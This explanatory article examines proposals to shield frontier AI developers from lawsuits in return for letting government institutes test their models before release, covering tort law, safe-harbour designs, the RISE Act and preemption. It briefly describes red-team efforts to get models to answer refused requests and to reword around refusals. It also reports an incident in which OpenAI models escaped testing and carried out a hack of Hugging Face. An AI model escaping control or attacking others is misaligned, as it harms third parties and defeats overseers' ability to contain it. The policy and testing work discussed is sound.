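# Liability protection for AI developers who let governments test their models before release

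## Government testing before release and the lawsuits developers could face

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them voluntarily let a government institute examine a new model before its public release, a practice called pre-deployment testing. Some developers and lawmakers have proposed that, in return for this access, a company should receive protection from some lawsuits by people harmed by the model, or from some state laws. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a version of this to the White House in 2025. Such a bargain would link technical testing to tort law, which have so far had little to do with each other.

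### What a test consists of

Government evaluators mainly check whether a model could help someone planning a serious crime involving, for example, a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon. They ask the model fixed sets of questions and score the answers. They give it tasks to carry out with software tools, such as breaking into a computer system built for the test. They also have specialists try to get it to answer requests it would normally refuse. The American and British institutes used these methods when they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

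One recent example of the test material is DualChem, a question set that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, developed with the American testing centre and released in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 chemistry questions, which experts chose and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed. The questions are realistic and ambiguous; one about how to synthesise a protein, for instance, could come from someone making a medicine or a poison. Scale tried the set on roughly 30 frontier models, which got about half the questions right; the best reached about 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. The figures are Scale's own, and a score on a question set does not directly measure the risk of injury. The set is meant to assess "uplift",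 the help a model gives a user beyond what that user already knows, which also matters a good deal in court.

Evaluators often test a version of a model that the public will never use. Developers frequently supply copies with reduced or absent safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the US government's latest testing agreements. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, evaluators can't learn what it could explain to someone who got around the refusal. Testing without full safeguards measures what the model can do, so someone must test the safeguards separately before anyone can judge the product on sale.

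NIST says this work is meant to share information, prompt voluntary improvements and give the government a clear view of what the models can do. Its description includes no passing score or certificate. A law that gave developers liability protection for testing would therefore have to specify whether they must do well in the tests or only take part.

### Who does the testing, and by what authority

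In the United States, a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, does the testing. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, following an October 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though it is still called CAISI in much of the debate about liability.

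The centre has no statute of its own. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press (AP). Two former officials told the AP that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there outright. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Some observers think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that it will soften findings that the industry dislikes. A legal protection that depended on the centre's tests would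 depend on an office that the executive can reshape at will.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill includes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, compared with the $10 million at most that Congress appropriated for 2026. Obernolte called the figure insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre's work would cost. The bill appears not to have become law by December 2026. Unless it passes before the new Congress sits in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

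Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has about eight times the American centre's budget but no stronger legal position. Founded in November 2023, it is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and lacks the powers of a regulator. It sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them. The two bodies have a memorandum with each other on joint research and a common approach to testing, as FedScoop reported in 2024. A British finding could serve as evidence in an American lawsuit, but it would have no special force there unless American law gave it some.

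Testing in the United States is also voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 kept it so, and the White House completed the testing framework in August without disclosing the document, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). A November 2026 bill would make testing mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to the most powerful models before release, for a 30-day review that the government could extend by another 30 days. Developers generally could not release a model until they had acted on the agency's recommendations, but they could go ahead if the review overran its deadline. Under such a law, the government would no longer need to offer legal protection in exchange for access, though Congress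 might still grant it to win the industry's support.

### What the two sides have promised each other

In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. Each company and the institute would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with its British counterpart. Memoranda of this kind are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a company could go back on its commitment and withhold a model without breaking the law.

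CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners on 5 May 2026, building on older partnerships that it had renegotiated to match the new administration's instructions. Like the older partnerships, the new ones provide for access to models before release and further study afterwards. The 2026 additions mostly concern national security. Evaluators from across the government may take part, tests can take place in classified settings, and the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists, gathers the evaluators' feedback. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

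Neither announcement mentions liability. The agreements do not appear to be public, and they may well contain clauses on confidentiality or on who pays if a test goes wrong. But they could hardly protect a developer from lawsuits by injured third parties, because a contract between an agency and a company does not take away the claims of people who never signed it. The developer would need a legislature to grant that protection.

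### What an injured person must prove

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others. Private people enforce it by suing. In the United States the rules are mostly state law, so they differ somewhat between states. Suppose a man uses a chatbot's chemistry advice to make a toxic gas and releases it in a railway station. A passenger whose lungs are damaged could sue the attacker, but because he probably has no money, the passenger will also consider suing the developer, which is wealthy.

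One route open to her is negligence, the ordinary claim for carelessness. She must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury and that she suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. Duty is often easy where a defendant's own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and much less so where the complaint is that the defendant failed to stop somebody else. Breach means falling short of the care that a reasonable developer would have taken. A well-known formula for this comes from Judge Learned Hand, who had to decide in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) whether a barge owner should have kept an attendant on board. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

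B < P × L

For a precaution that lowers a risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability. If a hypothetical filter costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, it saves $10 million in expected harm, and a developer that leaves it out has been negligent. Real figures are hard to get for a model that nobody has used yet, which is one reason a court would be interested in evidence from tests before release.

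The passenger could also sue under product liability law, which applies to those who sell defective products. The defect can be in manufacturing, where one item departs from its intended design, in the design itself, or in missing warnings. Sellers are liable for manufacturing defects however careful they were. But a claim about a model will nearly always concern its design or warnings, and the rules for those are closer to negligence. Many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, such as a version of the model with better safeguards that was feasible at acceptable cost. California also lets claimants argue that a product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under either test, the passenger must still prove that the defect caused her injury.

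Damage is the simplest element to establish for a passenger with scarred lungs, but other victims may be unable to establish it. A company that loses a week's revenue because a cyberattack shut down its supplier has suffered pure economic loss, which tort law often does not compensate without injury to a person or property.

### Why misuse makes causation hard

Causation has two parts, and a deliberate crime by a third party makes both harder to prove. The claimant must first show that the harm would not have happened but for the developer's failure. The developer will reply that the recipe for the poison was in any university library, or that the poisoner would have used a rival's model. The court must then consider the model's uplift, meaning how much it added to what the poisoner could already do. If the model told him nothing that he could not easily have found elsewhere, the claim fails,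 however careless the developer was.

She must then show that the connection is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible, which American lawyers call proximate cause. Older cases tended to treat an intentional crime as breaking the chain of causation. Under the modern rule, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord responsible after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord knew of earlier crimes in the building and had let its security lapse. But in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed shooting victims no duty of care in how they marketed and distributed their guns, because the link between any one maker and any one shooting was too remote. A developer's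 lawyers will compare it to the gun maker, which sells a lawful product to millions of strangers. The passenger's lawyers will compare it to the landlord, and will add that the developer, unlike a gun maker, can watch how customers use its product and cut them off.

A government test could help either side in a lawsuit. A finding of large uplift in chemistry would suggest that the developer could have foreseen the poisoning and that its model made a difference, while a finding of no uplift would support the defence on both points. A developer that submits to testing may therefore be creating evidence against itself, whether or not a new statute is passed.

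### How much the law has settled

American courts have only begun to address these questions, including whether an AI model is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide could not sue its publisher under product liability law, because the court would not apply that law to the ideas in a book. In May 2025, however, a federal trial judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies proceed. Her fourteen-year-old son had used the company's chatbot intensively before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning and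 other judges do not have to follow it.

That case concerned harm to the user. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the son's delusions. This case is closer to the passenger's position because the victim was not the user. But the claim rests on the chatbot's effect on a disturbed man's mind, so a court could accept it without addressing a developer's liability for a model that gives a clear-headed criminal the means to commit a crime. It is also unclear how far Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that protects websites from liability for what others post, covers text that a model generates.

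Legislatures have settled individual points. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The claimant still has to prove her whole case, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to the fault of others. AB 316 would hardly matter in the station case, because the developer would blame the poisoner rather than the AI. It would matter more if an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a hospital's network without being told to.

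Congress has not set a general rule. A House Democrat has circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). After the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, a business leaders' group called for AI liability rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions that call and a new version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, which would displace only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. A developer therefore cannot estimate its risk with much confidence, because it might win nearly every misuse case on causation or might lose a very large one.

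Some developers would instead like what is usually called a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a party from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Under copyright law, for example, a website does not pay damages for infringing material its users posted if it promptly removes the material when the owner complains and meets certain other conditions. A party that does not meet the conditions has not necessarily broken the law, and a claimant must still prove the case against it. For AI developers, the condition would be giving government testers access to their models. A test that is now at most evidence for a jury would then help determine whether a jury hears the case. "Safe harbour" also refers to a separate proposal to protect independent researchers who probe AI systems for flaws from lawsuits and account bans by developers.

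## The kinds of legal protection that could be offered

A legislature that wanted to reward developers for letting CAISI test their models could bar some lawsuits against them, or it could only let juries hear about the tests. A hypothetical case shows how much these options differ. CAISI tests a model before its release. Some months later, an attacker uses the model to break into a network of ten hospitals and shut it down for weeks, costing each hospital $200 million, or $2 billion in all. The attacker is abroad and has too little money to be worth suing, so the hospitals sue the developer for negligence. Assume that the attack ruined enough equipment that the rule against recovery for pure economic loss doesn't block their claim, that their own security was sound, and that they have no insurance.

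Without any special protection for the developer, the hospitals must prove each element of their case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The developer will first ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the law gives the hospitals no claim even if all their allegations are true. If that fails, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, a stage called discovery. The developer can then ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if no reasonable jury could find for the hospitals. If the judge doesn't grant it, the case goes to a jury unless the parties settle. If the hospitals win, the developer pays $2 billion; otherwise the hospitals bear the loss themselves.

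### From immunity to a rule of evidence

Immunity is the strongest protection. It ends a claim however badly the defendant behaved, except for stated exclusions. Suppose a statute says that nobody may recover damages from a developer for the misuse of a model that CAISI tested before release. Once the developer shows that the test took place, for which a letter from CAISI might be enough, the judge dismisses the case, probably before discovery. Even if the hospitals have proof that the developer left out a cheap filter that would have stopped the attack, no jury hears the case and the hospitals bear the whole $2 billion. The developer also avoids most of the legal costs and keeps its internal emails private.

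An affirmative defence is one that the defendant must raise and prove, and that defeats the claim if proved. It resembles immunity in court, because a defendant usually has to raise and prove an immunity too. The practical difference is that a statute creating an affirmative defence would typically require evidence of good conduct, such as proof that the developer corrected every serious fault CAISI reported. Suppose CAISI reported that a model would help users break into hospital billing systems, and the developer then trained it to refuse. Hospitals later sue, and their expert testifies that a small change of wording got round the refusals. A judge can seldom settle a factual dispute like that before trial, so a jury will probably hear it. If the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced, the defence fails because the developer has the burden of proof, and the hospitals can still win if they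 prove the rest of their case. If the developer proves the defence, it pays nothing, even if it was careless in some other way.

Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes that the developer was careful unless the hospitals overturn that assumption with evidence. This gives the developer less than it seems to, because the hospitals already have to prove carelessness. Under the default rule in federal courts, a presumption only obliges the other side to produce some evidence against it, which hospitals with a serious case would have anyway. A bare presumption would therefore defeat weak claims and few others. A legislature can strengthen it by requiring clear and convincing evidence to overturn it, or by restricting the kinds of evidence that count. Texas takes the second approach for products that met mandatory federal safety standards. A claimant there can overturn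 the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. Under a similar rule for AI, the hospitals would have to show that CAISI's test was inadequate or that the developer withheld relevant information from CAISI. If they had evidence of either, a jury would hear the case with the full $2 billion at stake.

A cap on damages doesn't change how fault is decided. The hospitals still have to prove their case, the jury sets the damages, and the judge reduces the award to the legal maximum. With a cap of $500 million per incident, the developer pays $500 million and the hospitals bear the other $1.5 billion, so each of the ten gets $50 million for a loss of $200 million. If the same $500 million cap applied to each claimant separately, it wouldn't reduce the award, because no single hospital lost that much.

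A cap can be worth more to a developer than a presumption when the claim is very large. Suppose the developer has a 30% chance of losing the hospital case. Its expected payment is 0.3 × $2 billion, or $600 million. If a presumption lowers the chance of losing to 20%, the expected payment falls to $400 million. If the developer instead has a $500 million cap and still has a 30% chance of losing, the expected payment falls to $150 million. The same cap wouldn't help against a $10 million claim, but a presumption would still lower the chance of losing.

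Excluding punitive damages would usually help a developer much less. These are extra damages meant to punish, and most states reserve them for conduct such as malice or conscious disregard of other people's safety. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court suggested that when ordinary damages are substantial, the Constitution may limit punitive damages to about the same amount. A jury that thought the developer had knowingly ignored the danger might therefore add about $2 billion in punitive damages. The exclusion would save the developer that amount, but it would still owe the $2 billion in ordinary damages. A developer that had only been careless would gain nothing, because it would not have faced punitive damages anyway.

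Under the weakest rule, testing is only evidence. Either side can tell the jury about the test, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. Courts mostly treat safety standards this way already. A company can show that it followed a standard, but the jury may still conclude that a reasonable company would have done more. In the hospital case, CAISI's findings would bear on foreseeability and uplift just as they do under existing law, and the developer could still owe the full $2 billion. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says that audits and other checks on AI systems can help injured people trace what caused their harm and help companies show that they followed a defensible process. One group told the agency that it feared "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability.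 That tactic would achieve little under this rule, because the jury could ignore a poor audit.

### Protecting the information that developers share

Some developers may worry less about paying damages than about what happens to the information they hand over. A legislature can protect that information without changing liability rules. Existing law protects some of it. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without authority commit a crime. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but an agency has to decide whether each document qualifies, and a requester who is refused can sue.

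Congress could remove that uncertainty by explicitly exempting test records. It did so for data on cyber threats in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that data. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would extend the act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). But Congress wrote the act for information such as signs of an attack and weaknesses in software, so it may well not cover a report on what a model can do.

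An exemption from public records requests would not stop the hospitals from getting the test results, because a court can order the developer to hand over its copy during discovery. To keep the results out of the trial, the legislature would have to bar parties from obtaining them or using them as evidence. Congress made such a rule for surveys of dangerous roads that states compile for a federal safety programme. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), but read it as not covering documents that an agency had gathered for other purposes. Under such a rule, the hospitals could not use CAISI's report but could still demand the developer's own tests, usage logs and emails. The hospitals would have to prove the same things, a jury could still hear the case, and the developer could still owe $2 billion.

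Keeping test results out of court would answer the objection that a developer creates evidence against itself by agreeing to a test. But CAISI's report may be the only independent evidence of what the developer knew, and NTIA has pointed out that people harmed by AI systems already struggle to get the information they need to sue. The rule would also have to apply to both sides. Otherwise, a developer could show the jury a good result while plaintiffs could not show a bad one, which would give the developer a considerable advantage.

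### What a developer would have to do

These protections are more or less generous depending on what the developer must do to qualify. The easiest condition to meet is giving access. The developer supplies the model, CAISI tests it, and a court can easily verify both facts. But a developer could then qualify for protection even if its model did terribly in every test. It may also be unclear which version of a model is protected. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says developers adjust their models almost weekly, and for this reason would rather regulate the company than the model. If the hospitals' attacker used a version from three months after the test, the parties could spend a year arguing about whether it was still the tested model, unless the statute settled the point.

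A duty to cooperate fully would require more. The developer might have to hand over its own test results, supply a copy of the model without safeguards and allow enough time for testing. The hospitals could then try to defeat the protection by finding an internal test that the developer had withheld from CAISI. But "fully" is a vague word for a statute. CAISI could certify that a developer had cooperated, but then a few of its staff would be deciding a question worth $2 billion to the parties.

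Requiring a developer to pass a test would tie the protection to the model's safety rather than to the developer's willingness to be examined. That would need a pass mark, and CAISI does not have one. A legislature could avoid setting one by requiring the developer to fix whatever faults the testers find. Someone would then have to decide whether each fix is good enough, and some faults have no known complete fix. For example, people keep finding new ways around safeguards against misuse. A statute might therefore have to require only reasonable efforts, which would bring back much of the argument about reasonable care that the protection was supposed to avoid. Ball would have private certifiers authorised by the government make the judgement, and California's SB 813 proposes a similar approach.

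The last common condition is monitoring after release, which can include watching for misuse, closing abusive accounts and reporting incidents. This condition would matter most to the hospitals, because the logs might show that the attacker had spent three weeks asking the model about hospital networks from a single account, which no test before release could have revealed. Ball notes that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot monitor use at all. A monitoring condition would exclude these developers unless the statute made an exception.

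### What the protection would leave out

Statutes that limit liability usually exclude developers that behaved very badly, and the line is commonly drawn at recklessness. A reckless developer, roughly, knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, whereas a negligent one may not have noticed the risk at all. Suppose an engineer warned in writing that the model was helping testers get into hospital systems, and a manager released it unchanged to meet a deadline. The hospitals could argue that this was reckless and ask for a jury even under an immunity statute. But the warning is in the developer's files, and federal courts expect a complaint to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, which the hospitals may not have before discovery. The value of the exclusion therefore depends largely on whether the judge allows some discovery before ruling on the immunity.

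Liability protections also usually exclude developers that make false statements. A developer that gave CAISI a weaker model than the one it meant to sell, or lied about its own tests, would lose the protection. A legislature can also exclude whole classes of claims. Ball's proposal, for example, covers tort claims over users' misuse but not claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes.

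Some statutes might also exclude harm above a threshold from protection, so that developers stay liable for catastrophes. They could borrow a definition from the June 2026 House draft, which uses it for safety planning and not for liability. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from causes that include a cyberattack carried out by a model. The hospitals lost $2 billion, but much of that may be cancelled operations and staff overtime, which are not property damage. If their ruined equipment and data were worth $900 million and no more than 50 patients died or were seriously injured, the exclusion would not apply and the developer would keep its protection.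 If they had lost another $200 million of equipment, the developer would be liable for everything. A legislature could also do the reverse and protect developers only against the largest claims, on the theory that ordinary ones will not bankrupt them.

### The RISE Act of 2025

On 12 June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill that combines several of these features, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act. The bill would make a developer "immune from civil liability for errors" that its AI product makes when a learned professional uses it to serve a client. A learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, holds a licence, owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgement.

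A developer can qualify for the bill's protection without government testing, but it must publish two documents before release and keep them current. One is a model card, which describes the product's training data, evaluations, intended uses and limits. The other is the model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including any hidden text it receives before a user's question. The developer may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justifies each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes.

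The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill preserves state-law claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The developer must update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses the immunity only where the failure to update causes harm after the 30 days end.

Suppose a doctor relies on a diagnostic model that misses a tumour. The patient cannot recover damages from a developer that qualifies for protection, even if the developer was careless, and must sue the doctor instead. Lummis presented this as keeping professionals responsible for their advice, and said that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" (Sen. Lummis's office, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). The bill's scope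 is limited, but within it the bill would bar ordinary negligence claims completely, so a patient whose doctor had reasonably trusted the model might have nobody to sue.

The immunity would also not be fully certain, because it requires a model card at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, and no agency would check that in advance. A court would decide whether the card met that standard only after somebody had been hurt, perhaps with experts on both sides, much as it would decide an affirmative defence.

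The RISE Act would not affect the hospitals' ability to sue, because their attacker was not a professional serving a client and the model did not make an "error". The bill defines an error as false, misleading or incomplete output or a failure to do what the product claims to do, and the attacker's malicious code worked.

The bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. The Senate had referred it there on the day it was introduced. It had no cosponsors in an April 2026 copy of the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. Its planned effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed, and the bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

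### Preempting state regulation

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The RISE Act would preempt a narrow class of lawsuits, but most of the argument in Congress has been about state AI regulation, which sets requirements for developers in advance, such as publishing a safety plan. Congress could preempt all of these requirements without affecting the hospitals' case, because negligence is a general rule made by judges that applies to other companies as well as AI companies.

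Whether a federal ban on state AI regulation would also block lawsuits would depend on its wording. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website warned that a ban on states "regulating" AI would block wrongful-death suits over self-driving cars and medical AI, arguing that the Supreme Court treats common-law and product liability claims as regulation. The Court has not always done so. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices barred a patient's lawsuit. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety equipment did not bar a widower's lawsuit, partly because the statute expressly preserved common-law claims. Congress can settle the matter with a savings clause, which lists the laws that a statute leaves in force.

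The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on advanced AI, has savings clauses that limit how much state law it would override. As introduced in July 2026, section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would preserve generally applicable law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Negligence law is generally applicable, so the developer would avoid some state regulation, but the hospitals could probably still sue and a jury could still award them $2 billion. Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model bill he drafted separately from his certification plan, makes a similar division. It would pause state AI regulation for three years and "clarify and reinforce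 the common law" to hold developers accountable.

Congress can also add to developers' liability while displacing state rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft in March 2026 that would preempt certain state AI rules and let injured people sue developers for negligence or under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. States could still enact stronger protections, according to a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Another Senate draft, described that September in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would put a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. For the hospitals, much would depend on whether they could sue under the federal duty themselves or had to wait for an agency to enforce it.

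### Who can grant protection

The president cannot take away the hospitals' claim. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot make an Ohio court dismiss a negligence suit. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. These measures may put pressure on states, but a state's law stays in force until a court blocks it or the state changes it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, strongly opposes the order, and he is right that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

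Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law through binding regulations if Congress has given them the power. The Federal Trade Commission voted in July 2026 to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted where they conflict with a federal scheme, but a policy statement does not bind a court. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient who had lost an arm after an injection sued the drug's manufacturer over its warning label. The federal drug regulator had approved the label and said its approvals should override such claims. The Supreme Court let her keep her damages and gave the regulator's opinion no weight. Unlike the drug regulator, CAISI does not approve products, so a developer would struggle to argue that a CAISI test alone displaced state law.

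Congress can abolish a state-law claim, attach conditions to it or limit the damages, because the Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme over state law. The Supreme Court upheld a federal cap on liability for nuclear accidents in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Political support for such a law is less certain. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

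A state legislature can change only its own state's tort law. If Illinois passed SB 3444, a bill to limit frontier developers' liability, a developer would have a defence to claims under Illinois law. But if its model harmed hospitals in Ohio and they sued there, the court would most likely apply the law of Ohio, where the damage happened, wherever the developer had its offices. A state's constitution can also block such limits. In 2010 Georgia's supreme court struck down a cap on damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases because it violated the right to a jury trial.

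## The case for exchanging legal protection for government access

OpenAI proposed the exchange to the White House on 13 March 2025, in reply to a request for ideas on a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, called for a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute. Companies would get a single "front door" to the government and would keep officials informed about their models' capabilities and risks. Agencies would set up testing facilities on secure federal premises.

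In return, the government would share classified intelligence about threats, make federal contracts easier to get and protect any information the companies handed over. It would also give participants "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". In an interview that Insurance Journal carried, Lehane said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

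Lehane didn't make clear how much protection he was asking for. The word "including" implies something beyond preemption, but he named nothing else. His one example of an unwelcome state measure was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed six months earlier. Preempting rules of that kind would probably still leave the ten hospitals free to sue for negligence. But Lehane also complained about the uncertainty that "state-based liability regimes" create, so he may have wanted protection from lawsuits too. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

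### Seeing models early, without the power to demand them

The argument for the exchange starts from the government's need to see a model before the public does. Before release, a developer can still retrain the model, add safeguards or hold it back, and software makers can fix weaknesses before attackers get a new tool for finding them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Officials also know things that developers don't, such as where past attempts to make a nerve agent went wrong, and they can't publish them for companies to use in their own tests.

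Developers already test their own models, but supporters of the exchange can argue that officials need more than the results, because a developer with a launch date is a poor judge of its own product and most of its staff have no access to classified information. A harder case for supporters is the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own models escaped testing and carried out the attack. The harm came during testing, so a government examination of the finished model might have come too late. That is a reason to let officials in earlier, which would require even more cooperation from the developer.

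CAISI relies on cooperation because it can't order anyone to hand over a model. A Biden executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report the results of their own safety tests, but it did not give officials access to the models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Supporters argue that if the government can't demand access, it has to offer developers something in return.

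The obvious objection is that Congress could give the government the power to require access. Lehane's footnote strengthens this objection, because the protection he wanted also needs an act of Congress, and Congress could use such an act to require access instead of offering protection in exchange for it. Supporters can answer that a mandate may not have the votes, since the industry would lobby against it and in favor of an exchange. They can add that it is hard to test a reluctant company's model well, because evaluators need a copy without safeguards, engineers who will explain it, and enough time.

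Developers' reluctance is a weaker argument for the exchange than it looks. Banks don't choose to have examiners, but the examiners still see the books because the law specifies what a bank must show them. A testing statute could do the same for AI developers. The remaining argument for the exchange rests on a judgement about politics, which could change quickly after a serious incident.

### Trade secrets and evidence for the other side

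An unreleased model is among the most valuable things a developer owns, and every outsider who handles it adds to the risk of a leak. A test may also produce the strongest evidence against the developer in a later lawsuit. Suppose CAISI tells a developer in March that its model can plan an attack on a hospital network, and the attack comes in June. The hospitals' lawyers will ask what the developer did in between. A developer that had declined the test would have no record of such a warning.

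Congress could remove much of the legal risk of government testing without limiting anyone's right to sue, by exempting test records from public records requests and barring their use as evidence in court. A developer that declines testing also faces legal risk. Its internal tests remain open to discovery, and a plaintiff's lawyer could tell the jury that it turned down a free examination by government specialists.

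Supporters can fairly reply that a rule keeping CAISI's report out of court protects the document, but the engineers who read it still know about the danger. Depending on how Congress wrote the rule, the hospitals' lawyers might be able to question them under oath about what they knew. That knowledge can turn a case of carelessness into one of recklessness and add punitive damages. Only protection against the claim itself removes that risk completely.

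But the developer in this example faces liability because it knew of a danger and did too little about it, which is a central concern of negligence law. If it had fixed the fault in April, CAISI's report would probably have been its best evidence. The fear of creating evidence is therefore a strong reason to avoid testing mainly for developers that expect to leave some of the findings unfixed. These will include some honest developers, because they can't fix everything.

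### The cost of differing state laws

Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the state legislatures in early 2025. He argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals, against whom states would find it harder to enforce their rules. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), his colleague Caitlin Niedermeyer warned Illinois legislators in 2026 that inconsistent requirements would cause friction "without meaningfully improving safety". Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology trade group, testified that smaller companies struggle to keep up with differing laws and that some companies might leave a state with unusual rules (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*).

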